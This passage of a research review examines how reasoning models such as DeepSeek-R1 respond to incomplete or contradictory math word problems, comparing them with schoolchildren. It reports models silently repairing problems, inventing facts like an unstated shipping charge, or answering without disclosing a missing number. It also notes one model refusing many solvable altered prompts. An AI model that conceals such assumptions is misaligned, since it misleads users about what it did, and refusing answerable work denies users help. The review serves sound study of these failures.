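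Ma and colleagues published the sound version, so we know that the donation was one quarter. A model that sees only the flawed version cannot determine this. Checking its arithmetic does not help, because each of these answers is correct under its own assumption and the text does not indicate which assumption to make.

When a problem's numbers are consistent, a contradiction usually comes from the solver's own mistake, and correcting the mistake removes it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes an example in which a model must find an angle of a polygon. The model starts from a wrong assumption, arrives at 360 = 90, and then sets up a better equation, in which the angle equals (n − 2) × 180° − 1,070° and lies between 0° and 180°. Only n = 8 works, which gives 10°. A model that treats the Zaid problem the same way will look for an error in its own arithmetic that isn't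 there.

### A trace on a missing number

Fan and colleagues identified five patterns in a trace by s1.1-32B, an open-weight model trained on a small set of DeepSeek-R1's traces. The model rereads the question, recalls knowledge, proposes an assumption, expresses doubt about its own reasoning, and pauses to check. All five also occur in a trace by R1, of which they published all but 24 paragraphs. R1 was working on an incomplete problem: Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, so what was the original price?

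1. **Rereading.** R1 restates the question and notes that "last year's" might imply a discount, though the text doesn't mention one.
2. **Recalling knowledge.** Best-sellers sometimes sell at a standard discount, R1 writes, but not always.
3. **Proposing an assumption.** Perhaps the question is about sales tax, in which case the original price would be below $19.50.
4. **Doubting itself.** R1 asks whether the problem is incomplete and writes that without a discount the price is "impossible to determine". This is the right diagnosis, and R1 could stop here.
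5. **Proposing more assumptions.** The discount might be 25%. An earlier question in a set might have stated it. Or it might be a trick question, and the price never changed.
6. **Pausing to check.** R1 copies out the question again and again finds no discount.

The model then calls the original price P, tries 20% as an example, and writes that it has no percentage to put in the equation. After the omitted paragraphs, it is still writing about sales tax and which country the problem comes from. It finally uses a 25% discount and answers $26. In its reply, it calls 25% a common assumption but does not mention that the question lacks a number.

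R1's guess of 25% matches the discount in the original GSM8K problem, whose answer is $26. R1 may have seen the problem in training. It may also have chosen 25% because shops often use that discount, or because it gives a whole number of dollars, whereas 20% gives $24.375. If the guess came partly from memory, some of the search on altered benchmark problems may be an attempt to recover the original, which would not be possible with a newly written problem.

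The guesses get stranger when the text constrains the answer less. Fan and colleagues asked s1.1 for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, another incomplete problem. In its trace, the model counts the letters in "gamma", adds the position of Ξ in the Greek alphabet and gets 19. Much later, it is choosing between 17, the sum of the two letters' positions in the alphabet, and 63, the sum of their values as Greek numerals. It answers 63 and suggests that the double parentheses might be a typo.

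A model can also keep returning to the same sentence in the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses competition problems made unanswerable, mostly by removing or blurring information. One example asks for the value of an expression with an operation that the problem never defines. In the published excerpt, the model writes "Wait, but the problem says" three times, each time followed by the same quotation from the problem. The first time, it considers what answer is expected. The second time, it correctly writes that the information may be insufficient, but it treats this as one possibility among several, and the third time it asks whether the operation is associative.

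The five patterns are a reasonable description of these traces, but other readers might divide the traces differently. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, object that sorting traces by eye is subjective and can miss less obvious patterns. They instead grouped sentences by the model's internal activations, then had a language model name the groups. They settled on 5 to 15 groups, depending on the model. When they repeated the grouping five times for one model, about 93% of the groups matched from one run to the next. They did not study flawed problems, so their work doesn't show whether Fan and colleagues' five patterns would form separate groups.

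### Traces on conflicting numbers

An assumption can fill the gap in an incomplete problem without contradicting the text, as the 25% discount does in Kyle's problem. When a problem is inconsistent, most assumptions require the model to disregard a statement in the text, and that statement is still there when the model rereads the problem.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace of a model looking for a reading that works. The paper's benchmark, PCBench, pairs sound problems with flawed copies. In half of the flawed copies, a new sentence contradicts either another sentence or a conclusion that follows from several of them. The other half are sound problems accompanied by a faulty solution. In one inconsistent problem, a skein of yarn has 364 yards, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, and her grandmother uses half a skein. An added sentence then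 gives Mariah's amount as 182 yards, which is half a skein, and the question is how much yarn they used in total.

There are at least three ways out:

- If Mariah used a quarter of a skein, the total is 91 + 182 = 273 yards.
- If she used 182 yards, the total is 182 + 182 = 364 yards.
- If both statements about her are right and the length of the skein is wrong, a skein has 728 yards and the total is 182 + 364 = 546 yards.

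R1 first writes that the quarter might be a "red herring", then that the redundant information might be a test. It rereads the wording, writes that the problem might be badly translated or misprinted, and rechecks the numbers. Next it tries reading the quarter as a share of all the yarn used. Finally it writes that the statements contradict each other, calls the quarter a distractor and answers 364. The reply makes a silent repair by stating that Mariah's 182 yards are half a skein, without mentioning that the problem says a quarter.

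Li and colleagues made problems of this type by working out a consequence of the conditions, changing it and inserting the false version. Here the true consequence is 91 yards and the false one is 182. R1 kept the inserted error and dropped one of the original conditions, so its repair also doesn't restore the original problem. The tax models in Sadowski and Chudziak's study mostly answered as if the added sentence were absent.

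Other traces and replies published by Li and colleagues give different reasons for choosing between statements:

| Problem | Conflict | Answers | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers at a school | Twice or three times as many boys as girls | 36 or 48 | DeepSeek-V3 answers 48 because the second statement is "more specific" |
| Letters in two names | The sister's name has 7 letters by calculation and 5 by statement | 13 or 11 | DeepSeek-V3 answers 11, using the stated length |
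| New students by the end of May | Five monthly doublings or a factor of 2³ | 310 or 70 | o4-mini answers 70, using the stated factor |

The reason given for 48 is false, since the two statements about boys and girls differ only in the number. In another example, about library books, a model chooses the second of two percentages because it comes later in the text. There is no reason to expect this rule to work in PCBench, which inserts the contradictory sentence at a random position.

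V3, which has no reasoning training, points out the contradiction in both of its replies before answering. The published reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini mentions a possible "slight mix-up" about the number of doublings, but its reply does not. These examples show that a long search can end with a choice no better justified than the one V3 makes in a sentence. The examples don't show how often either model behaves this way, because Li and colleagues selected them as illustrations.

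### Counting words and repetitions

Counts give a better idea of how typical these traces are. Fan and colleagues counted certain words in replies to their sound and incomplete GSM8K problems. The first two number columns below give R1's average count per reply. The last two give that average divided by the average length of R1's replies to the same kind of problem.

| Words | Sound | Incomplete | Sound, per 1,000 tokens | Incomplete, per 1,000 tokens |
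| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| perhaps, maybe, might | 4.3 | 44.7 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| but | 7.3 | 49.4 | 6.0 | 15.2 |
| alternatively | 1.7 | 16.9 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| wait | 3.5 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| check | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about ten times as often when a number was missing. This was partly because its responses were longer, but the rate per token still rose about fourfold. The word "check" became less frequent per token. Relative to length, R1 therefore guessed far more and, judging by that one word, checked less.

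The other three reasoning models showed the same broad pattern. For example, the count of "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rose from 7.8 to 84.8 for s1.1, and from 12.4 to 94.1 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The four models in this comparison without reasoning training hardly used these words on either kind of problem. They also wrote slightly fewer paragraphs when a number was missing, while R1's paragraph count rose from 21 to 54.

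To see whether those paragraphs repeat each other, Fan and colleagues converted each paragraph of s1.1's replies into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared every pair. Two paragraphs with the same meaning score close to 1. The average was slightly higher on incomplete problems (0.50) than on sound ones (0.45). The comparison includes only replies of more than 50 paragraphs, and only the first 50 paragraphs of each. Replies that long are fairly ordinary for incomplete problems but unusual for sound ones, where s1.1 averages 29 paragraphs. Comparing only long replies removes some of the effect of length, but the long replies to sound problems may themselves be repetitive, in which case the difference between typical replies would be larger.

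#### Repetition on mostly inconsistent problems

Ma and colleagues used three other measures, and most of their problems are inconsistent:

- **Reflection:** how many times a reply contains phrases such as "rethink" or "I misunderstood".
- **Repetition:** how many strings of ten consecutive tokens occur more than once in the same reply.
- **Normalized token entropy:** how evenly a reply spreads its tokens over different words and symbols.

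On flawed problems, reflection rose sharply in the reasoning models but not in the others. Repetition rose in nearly all models, with the largest increases in the reasoning models. This suggests that the circling Fan and colleagues found with missing numbers also happens when numbers conflict. However, both measures are counts per reply, and a longer reply can contain more repeated strings and reflective phrases.

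The entropy measure is meant to correct for length. If a reply has T tokens and a share pᵢ of them are token i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and normalized entropy = H / log₂ T

A reply of eight different tokens has H = 3 and log₂ 8 = 3, so it scores 1. An eight-token reply that alternates between two tokens has H = 1 and scores 1/3. The reasoning models' replies scored 0.1 to 0.15 lower on average for flawed problems, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a sign of repetitive loops.

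Length alone could produce much of that drop. As a text grows, log₂ T keeps increasing, but H levels off because the writer reuses the same common words. If H is 8 bits for both a 1,000-token reply and a 4,000-token reply, the shorter one scores 0.80 and the longer one 0.67, a difference of 0.13. A fairer test would compare equally long passages from replies to the two kinds of problem. The repeated strings are more direct evidence of loops, but they also need to be compared at equal length.

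### When doubt first appears

In Kyle's problem, R1 wrote that the price was impossible to determine in its fourth paragraph. Fan and colleagues measured how early this usually happens by giving GPT-4o one paragraph of a trace at a time. For each paragraph, GPT-4o judged whether it expressed doubt that the problem stated everything needed. These are the results for the incomplete GSM8K problems:

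| Model | Traces with any doubt | First doubtful paragraph, on average | Paragraphs per reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 83.3% | 3.9 | 55 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.6% | 1.8 | 98 |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 80 |

So R1 typically expressed doubt within the first twentieth of its reply. Even so, it seldom abstained.

Fan and colleagues repeated GPT-4o's judgements three times because they were unstable. They report no rate for sound problems, which makes the first column hard to interpret. If GPT-4o wrongly found doubt in one paragraph out of ten, a trace of 54 paragraphs would almost certainly contain a false alarm, but the first would come at about paragraph 10 on average. For the first random false alarm to come at paragraph 2 on average, GPT-4o would have to wrongly find doubt in half of all paragraphs. The early timing is therefore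 better evidence than the high percentages.

The judge's question also covers mild doubts. In its first paragraph about Kyle, R1 already writes that the text doesn't mention a discount, and GPT-4o might count this as doubt, but R1 only concludes that the problem has no answer three paragraphs later. The averages show when a model first mentions a gap, and an explicit diagnosis may come later.

These figures apply only to incomplete problems, and when a model first expresses doubt should depend on the flaw. Doubt should come later in the Zaid problem than in one with an obvious contradiction, because the flaw in the Zaid problem appears only during the calculation. Ma and colleagues count reflective phrases but don't report where the first one occurs, so their results can't confirm this.

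### Do models mistake an impossible problem for a hard one?

Models may search for so long because they respond to an impossible problem as they would to a difficult one. The first few attempts fail on both, and on a difficult problem it makes sense to keep trying. If this explanation is right, traces on hard but solvable problems should look similar.

Some models write about as much on incomplete easy problems as on harder problems that can be solved. Fan and colleagues found that R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on incomplete grade-school problems and 3,200 on solvable competition-level problems from MATH. OpenAI's o3-mini also wrote about the same amount on both, but o1 wrote three times as much on the MATH problems as on the incomplete ones.

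Models use similar wording on solvable problems too, so a model that writes "can't be right" again and again may just be failing at one. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 960 traces by a small Nvidia reasoning model on solvable AIME problems. They searched for hedging, changes of approach, recalculated values and phrases such as "which is impossible" or "can't be right". The longest traces were the least accurate. Among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more recalculated values and, to a lesser extent, more phrases about contradictions. Explicit changes of approach were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in correct ones.

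*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that models can write more when they fail than when they succeed, even on problems that have an answer. On items beyond the models' usual capacity, the median correct trace used about 2,100 reasoning tokens, and the median trace with a wrong number used about 2,700. Traces that gave no number used about 6,400, and nearly all of these stopped only because they reached the token limit.

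Models can have a general tendency to continue past a correct result, even when the task is easy for them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. On easy puzzles, the models often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, later attempts were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones.

A model may also be sticking to its first impression, which in a flawed word problem would be that the problem has an answer. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined the reasoning of open-weight models on interactive CAPTCHAs, which are visual tasks with a solution. Models that started with a wrong belief usually returned to it even after working out most or all of the correct solution. Invented observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of traces and 85% of the longest quarter. The comparison is loose because a false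 belief about a picture differs from trust in a question, but R1 shows a similar pattern when it identifies what is wrong with Kyle's problem and then goes back to guessing discounts.

The best evidence against simple confusion is that R1 writes doubts about the question itself. In the yarn trace, it writes that there may be a misprint or a bad translation, and in Kyle's case that the problem may be incomplete. The phrases that Lee and colleagues count as changes of approach, such as "this approach is wrong", concern the model's own method. A model that treated the problem as merely difficult would be unlikely to write doubts about the question.

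The published counts do not separate the two kinds of doubt. Ma and colleagues' list, for instance, includes "I misunderstood", which could express either. A simple test would be to count words such as "typo" and "misprint" in traces on flawed problems and in equally long traces on solvable ones. For now, it seems likely that models use much of the same search behaviour on impossible and difficult problems but often write something that distinguishes the two.

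Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models of 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may search differently. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made AIME problems hard to read, for example by reversing words or mixing two problems together, and told the models how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by up to 54% among several open-weight reasoning models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the altered prompts, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of them. All of the problems had answers, so the result doesn't show what the stronger models would write about a problem without one.

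### What a trace can show about the reasoning behind it

Word counts don't distinguish between different uses of a word. "Might" can introduce a guess about a missing discount or a harmless remark about method, and "check" can refer to a payment. A more serious problem is that the model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an extreme example with solvable grade-school problems. In one, each bass has 11 of one kind of bone, each shark has the same number of another kind, and the task is to find how many bones a shark has. The model's trace is about canned peas, broth and chicken wings, with every quantity equal to zero. The model correctly answers 11, but the computation that produced this answer does not appear in the trace.

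*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* classified 697 wrong traces and 305 correct ones, and found that models rarely work out the answer in the visible text. In 30 of the 80 correct traces on items beyond the models' usual capacity, the model never carried out the enumeration the task called for. The paper treats traces as evidence of behaviour, not as a record of the computation. It also notes that some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, so how often "perhaps" appears there partly reflects how the summary was written.

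The same caution applies to R1's yarn trace. R1 wrote "misprint" and "distractor" before it answered 364, but the trace doesn't establish that the idea of a distractor led to that answer. R1 might have been likely to answer 364 from the start and written the explanation afterwards, or the pages of doubt might have had no effect on the result. To find out, researchers would have to change the trace partway through and see whether the answer changes.

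## How the reasoning ends: an answer, a refusal or no conclusion

Liu and colleagues gave 1,000 flawed competition-style problems to five open-weight reasoning models and sorted the replies into three types. Three of the models are small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the other two are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each reply was limited to 10,000 tokens.

| Type of reply | What the model does |
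| --- | --- |
| Correct abstention | Finishes its reasoning and writes "I don't know", or explains why the problem has no answer |
| Hallucinated answer | Finishes its reasoning and gives a definite answer, with no such explanation |
| Cognitive fixation | Reaches no conclusion within the token limit |

A reply counts as "cognitive fixation" if it has no conclusion, whatever the cause. With more tokens, some of these replies might have ended in an answer or a refusal. DeepSeek trained R1 with a limit of at least 32,768 tokens, so a 10,000-token limit is tight for models that learned from R1's traces.

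Their example of a hallucinated answer comes from a problem about buying an appliance through a television advertisement. The model writes that the advertised price is three payments of $29.98 plus a $9.99 shipping and handling charge, but the problem never mentions this charge. Adding it brings the total to $99.93, which lets the model calculate how much the buyer saves. It answers 6, presumably meaning cents. The invented charge is a silent repair of an incomplete problem, because the model presents it as part of the offer, and someone who read only the trace would think the problem had given the $9.99.

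These problems come from a collection called SUM, which covers five kinds of flaw: a missing fact, a vague fact, a missing question, an unrelated object and an unrealistic condition. Only an unrealistic condition clearly makes a problem inconsistent, so the results probably apply mainly to incomplete problems.

### How often the models abstained

Liu and colleagues told the models to use only the information given and to add no assumptions, so a model that invented a number was breaking an instruction. If a problem lacked information or was unsolvable, the models were to write "I don't know" and give a reason. Without this explicit permission to refuse, the abstention rates would probably be lower, since a hint alone greatly raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's detection rate in Rahman and colleagues' test.

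The exact rates come from two smaller test sets: 284 competition-style problems from SUM, which people had checked, and 300 simpler word problems from a collection called UMWP. The simpler problems are based on GSM8K, SVAMP and two similar sets, and they also mix different kinds of flaw. These are the percentages of replies of each type:

| Model | Competition: abstained | Competition: answered | Competition: no conclusion | Word problems: abstained | Word problems: answered | Word problems: no conclusion |
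| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 | 30.7 | 53.3 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 25.0 | 38.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 | 80.0 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 17.9 | 27.8 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 0.3 |

When these models failed to abstain on the simpler word problems, they usually gave an answer. On the competition-style problems, all five failed to reach a conclusion more often than they gave an answer.

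Unfinished replies explain much of the difference in abstention between the two sets. Among replies that reached a conclusion, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained in 38% on the competition-style problems and 37% on the word problems. In the same order, the figures are 75% and 83% for Qwen3-14B, and 60% and 50% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The harder problems therefore seem to lower the abstention rate mainly by keeping models from finishing. This comparison is rough, since the problems a model doesn't finish may also be the ones whose flaws it is least likely to find.

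The reported reply lengths don't quite fit these percentages. If 55.3% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's replies had used all 10,000 tokens, its average reply length on the flawed competition-style problems would be at least 5,530 tokens, but Liu and colleagues report 5,088. Either some replies stopped before the limit without reaching a conclusion, or the average leaves some tokens out.

Models that abstained usually gave the right reason, so most abstentions were not just a safe default. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared their explanations with GPT-4o's and accepted any that captured the main idea. The rate of correct explanations was 85% to 93% of the abstention rate, depending on the model and the test set.

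Allowing models to refuse can make them less accurate, though. Tian and colleagues compared prompts that asked only for solutions or only for rejections with a prompt that asked for both. With the combined prompt, models solved fewer sound problems and rejected fewer flawed ones, and this conflict between solving and rejecting was worse in smaller models. The flawed problems included incomplete ones as well as inconsistent ones, and the models had no reasoning training.

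### From suspicion to an answer

Fan and colleagues, who used only incomplete problems, found that models that expressed doubt during their reasoning mostly did not go on to abstain. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of responses with a written doubt that did not end in abstention. The true share could be higher, because the calculation assumes that every abstention followed a written doubt.

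| Model | Problems | Traces with doubt | Replies that abstain | Doubtful traces not followed by abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K, number missing | 95.5% | 16.5% | at least 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | GSM8K, number missing | 83.3% | 24.6% | at least 70% |
| s1.1-32B | GSM8K, number missing | 100% | 16% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Undefined formula | 100% | 6% | 94% |
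| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | Undefined formula | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | Undefined formula | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| s1.1-32B | Undefined formula | 100% | 18% | 82% |

Every trace on the formulas contained some doubt, but R1 abstained on only 3 of the 50 and QwQ-32B on none.

In Fan and colleagues' results, models that express doubt in writing usually don't abstain. They conclude that the models can tell that a premise is missing but do not "dare" to abstain. That is a stronger claim than the results support, because some of the doubts may have been mild, and some replies not counted as abstentions may still have warned the reader about the missing number.

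### Ways of committing to a number

A model that gives a number may report the impossible result, as GPT-4.1 did when it answered that Jill had −3 peaches. It may also repair the problem, with or without saying so, or end with a guess that its earlier reasoning doesn't support.

Strohmaier and colleagues come closest to counting these outcomes separately. They gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, sending each problem to each model five times, and told the models only that they were solving a mathematical word problem. Of the problems, 27 lacked necessary information or described an impossible situation, so each model's results on flawed problems come from 135 replies. One researcher sorted all the replies by hand, and a second rater independently sorted 8% of them. Their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

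The five models together declined to answer in about a third of their replies to flawed problems. Most of these refusals were to problems like the captain's age, where the question clearly has nothing to do with the numbers. The models answered more often when the flaw was subtler. Over all the flawed problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 calculated an answer without comment in 29% of its replies and pointed out the flaw but calculated anyway in 16%. It therefore warned the reader in only about a third of the replies that used the numbers as given. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model without reasoning training, pointed out the flaw but calculated anyway in 3% of its replies. GPT-5 changed the problem or added an assumption in 24%.

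That 24% may include both silent and flagged repairs. One reply in this category, from o3, states that people stop buying Christmas cards after Christmas and so puts sales for the next three months at about zero. This reply states its assumption, but the category also allows replies that don't. Liu and colleagues also combine the two. They count a definite answer as hallucinated unless the reply separately states that the problem is unanswerable, even if it states its assumption. Dekoninck and colleagues mark the two differently, but only for proofs. No published study of arithmetic word problems appears to count silent and flagged repairs separately.

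#### Guesses at the end of a trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, developed a way to detect late guesses. They worked with solvable problems, mostly from the AIME competition. They cut a trace at some point, let the model complete it 128 times from there and recorded how often the final answer was right. This share estimates the trace's "potential" at that point:

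potential = probability of a correct final answer, given the problem and the trace so far

If 96 of the 128 completions are right, the potential is 0.75. Useful reasoning should raise the potential before the end of the trace. If it stays near zero through almost the whole trace and then jumps just before a correct answer, the model probably guessed. In one trace by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, nearly all the reasoning makes no progress. The model then answers 80 and writes that its earlier reasoning doesn't support this answer. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that it chose a whole number because competition answers are usually whole numbers.

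Such late jumps occurred in 20% of the correct traces analysed from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10% of those from Qwen3-0.6B and none of those from Qwen3-32B. These figures include only guesses that happened to be right, so they don't show how often the models guessed overall.

The measure doesn't directly apply to a flawed problem, which has no single correct answer. Researchers could instead track how likely a model is, throughout its reasoning, to end on the number it eventually gives. If R1 became likely to answer $26 only at the end of its trace about Kyle's book, that answer would look like a late guess.

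### Do people question such problems?

Fan and colleagues write that people are often immune to missing premises and quickly question the problem, but they report no measurements of people. The adults in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study partly fit this description, though they had first seen examples of unanswerable questions. Schoolchildren often do much worse.

The captain's age problem, which is incomplete, comes from *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* (1980), by the primary-school team of the IREM in Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching. In that study, 76 of 97 pupils (78%) calculated an age. They were in the second and third years of primary school and about seven to nine years old.

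The team then gave similar problems to 289 more pupils and asked them what they thought of each problem. Some pupils expressed a doubt but answered anyway:

| What the pupil did | Second and third years | Fourth and fifth years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered without expressing doubt | 127 (74%) | 23 (19%) |
| Answered but expressed doubt | 16 (9%) | 13 (11%) |
| Said that nobody could answer the question | 20 (12%) | 74 (63%) |
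| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| Handed in a blank sheet | 8 (5%) | 3 (3%) |
| Total | 171 | 118 |

Of the pupils who expressed doubt or refused, 44% of the younger group and 15% of the older group still gave an age based on the numbers. The comparable share for R1 on problems with a missing number is at least 83%. By this measure, the pupils acted on their doubts far more often. However, the pupils were commenting on a problem at a teacher's request, whereas GPT-4o identified R1's doubts from R1's working. The captain problems are also more obviously flawed than the problems with a missing number.

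A closer match is the set in which Fan and colleagues attached questions to the wrong stories, as with Paco's cookies and the pencils. R1 abstained on 84.3% of these problems, more often than even the older pupils refused to answer.

The pupils' explanations suggest that many of them judged a problem by whether its answer was plausible. One fourth-year pupil was asked for a shepherd's age, given 125 sheep and 5 dogs. Adding gave 130 and subtracting gave 120, both too old, so the pupil divided and settled on 25. In a class of 28, nine pupils rejected a problem about a captain and some sheep but then calculated a teacher's age from seven rows of four tables, getting 28, a believable age for a teacher. R1 may also have settled on its 25% discount for Kyle's book because it seemed plausible.

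#### Word problems that need some knowledge of the world

Verschaffel and colleagues tested 75 Flemish fifth-graders, aged 10 and 11, on ten pairs of word problems in 1994. One problem in each pair needed only routine arithmetic, and the other required some thought about the real situation. De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, give an example: Bruce lives 17 kilometres from school and Alice lives 8 kilometres from the same school, so how far apart do they live? The distance could be anything from 9 to 25 kilometres, so this problem is incomplete. Others in this tradition do have an answer, such as how many one-metre planks someone can saw from four planks of 2.5 metres. (The answer is eight, because two half-metre pieces don't make a plank.)

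Only 17% of the pupils' reactions to the more demanding problems took account of the real situation, even though an unrealistic answer with a realistic comment counted. About half the reactions were realistic on two of the ten problems, and between 0% and 17% were on the other eight. Researchers found similar results in several other countries. In Switzerland, Reusser and Stebler found in *Every word problem has a solution* (1997) that students readily "solve" even unsolvable problems without regard to reality.

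Pupils can also fail to make sense of a sound problem. An American test in 1982 asked 13-year-olds how many buses 1,128 soldiers need if each bus holds 36. *A Teacher in the Trenches of the Nation's Math Wars* (The New York Times, 2000) reports that 70% divided correctly, but few gave the right answer, 32. The answer "31, remainder 12" was more common. The problem is consistent and complete, so it tests whether pupils interpret a result, not whether they reject a question.

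A later experiment with a similar bus problem suggests that the setting matters. Only 2 of 20 children gave a realistic answer on an ordinary arithmetic test, but 16 of 20 did when they had to telephone and order minivans for a party. Warnings had at best a weak effect. In three studies reviewed by De Corte and colleagues, including one by Reusser and Stebler, researchers told some pupils beforehand that certain problems might be difficult or unsolvable, and most of those pupils still treated the problems as routine. Some language models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, respond far more strongly to such a hint.

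De Corte and colleagues conclude that the pupils have the necessary ability but are following what they take to be the rules of school mathematics: every problem makes sense, contains all the information needed, and has one numerical answer. A 13-year-old who knew the relevant real-world facts told an interviewer, "I would never think to include them in a math problem." According to the review, there was still little direct evidence for these beliefs.

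Teachers may encourage unrealistic answers. In a study of 332 student teachers, 52% of their answers to seven word problems that called for real-world knowledge were unrealistic. When they marked pupils' work, they accepted 56% of the unrealistic answers as correct but only 47% of the realistic ones. In *Pre-service teachers' perspective toward problematic word problems*, Rafiepour, Khazaie and Verschaffel (2025) interviewed trainee teachers and found that some gave unrealistic answers because they never recognized that real-world knowledge was relevant, while others recognized this but deliberately left that knowledge out. The second group resembles a model that writes a doubt in its trace and answers anyway.

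#### Comparing models with pupils

Pupils also answer senseless problems, so doing so is not unique to language models. A numerical answer is weak evidence that the solver missed the flaw. The children who ordered minivans managed what most children taking the arithmetic test did not, and a model that answers one prompt with a number may likewise point out the flaw when prompted differently.

Strohmaier and colleagues argue that models don't make sense of word problems at all, because a model turns text directly into a solution, one token at a time, without first building a picture of the situation. But a model also produces its refusals one token at a time, so the mechanism alone can't explain why the same model declines to give the captain's age but answers a problem that is impossible in a subtler way. Strohmaier and colleagues also suggest that models learn to expect a definite answer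 because most problems in their training data have one. That explanation fits the uneven results better.

The studies cannot establish whether models generally do better or worse than children. Strohmaier and colleagues think that models probably do better, but they collected no data from pupils. They tested models on 39 classic problems from the research on pupils, most of them flawed or dependent on real-world knowledge, and judged 51% of GPT-3.5-turbo's replies and 80% of GPT-5's acceptable. Both figures are well above the Flemish pupils' 17%, even though the rule for the models was stricter and, on most of these problems, did not accept an unrealistic answer with a comment. But the two sets of problems differ, and the captain's age problem has been famous for decades, so the models may have learned the expected response from their training data.

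Similar answers also do not show that models and pupils have similar reasons. Researchers could ask the pupils for their reasons and hear about the rules of school mathematics. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that a model asked how it reached an answer only generates more text and cannot look back on how it produced the earlier text. To find out whether the model had recognized the flaw in the problem, researchers need evidence from the reasoning process itself.

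## Whether models know that the problem is impossible

A model that reports −20 votes may lack the knowledge that a vote count cannot be negative, or may fail to apply it. To find out which, Ma and colleagues took phrases such as "there are 2.5 people" from their flawed problems and asked models whether each phrase made sense. General-purpose and reasoning models typically did well. Several models specialized for mathematics did noticeably worse, which may be one reason such models score poorly on flawed problems.

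A model can recognize unreasonable phrases and still miss flaws in whole problems. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5 on 30 phrases with impossible quantities, such as a recipe that calls for −2 eggs, and 30 with misused units, such as walls that are 1 gram thick. GPT-3.5 rejected 93% of the impossible quantities and all of the misused units, but it flagged only 33% of the flawed problems when it had to work through whole problems step by step.

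Every phrase in this test is unreasonable, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks. The test also states the impossible quantity, whereas in the Zaid problem the model would first have to calculate it.

### Interrupting the reasoning

Liu and colleagues looked for signs partway through a trace that the model recognized the question was unanswerable. They took traces in which the model had not abstained and stopped it at intermediate points. If the trace had reached no conclusion, they stopped at the word "wait". If it had ended in a made-up answer, they stopped at paragraph breaks, because these traces are usually shorter. At each point they told the model to answer immediately, and separately asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable.

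In more than half of the traces without a conclusion, the model correctly abstained at at least one of these points. It also abstained in a notable share of the traces that had ended in a made-up answer, and larger models did so more often.

With 50 stopping points per trace, however, a model that wrote "I don't know" at random 2% of the time would do so at least once in 64% of traces. Liu and colleagues recognized that such a short reply could occur by chance, so they also asked for explanations. The models gave correct explanations for a high percentage of the questions.

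But asking why a question is unanswerable tells the model that it is unanswerable. A model that hadn't detected the flaw could still find it once told to look. The explanations therefore show that the models can diagnose these flaws, but not whether they had done so before being asked. A better test would be to ask a neutral question, such as whether the problem has an answer. Another would be to ask for the flaw in a sound problem and measure how often the model reports one.

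Another experiment by Liu and colleagues roughly indicates how selective the early abstentions are. Whenever a model wrote "I don't know" at a stopping point, they added an instruction to abstain if anything was missing. This lowered accuracy on sound competition-style problems by 0.7 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, which suggests that the models either don't always write "I don't know" on sound problems or often go on to answer correctly when they do.

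Liu and colleagues also measured how confidently the models abstained at the stopping points. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the n tokens of its answer, then

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is about 0.71. Traces that later failed had lower confidence in "I don't know" than traces that ended in correct abstention, and they produced it at fewer stopping points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often recognize the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it. The measurement fits that account, but it would look much the same if the models didn't recognize the flaw, because a model that is unlikely to write "I don't know" halfway through is probably unlikely to write it at the end, whatever the reason.

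### Reading a model's activations

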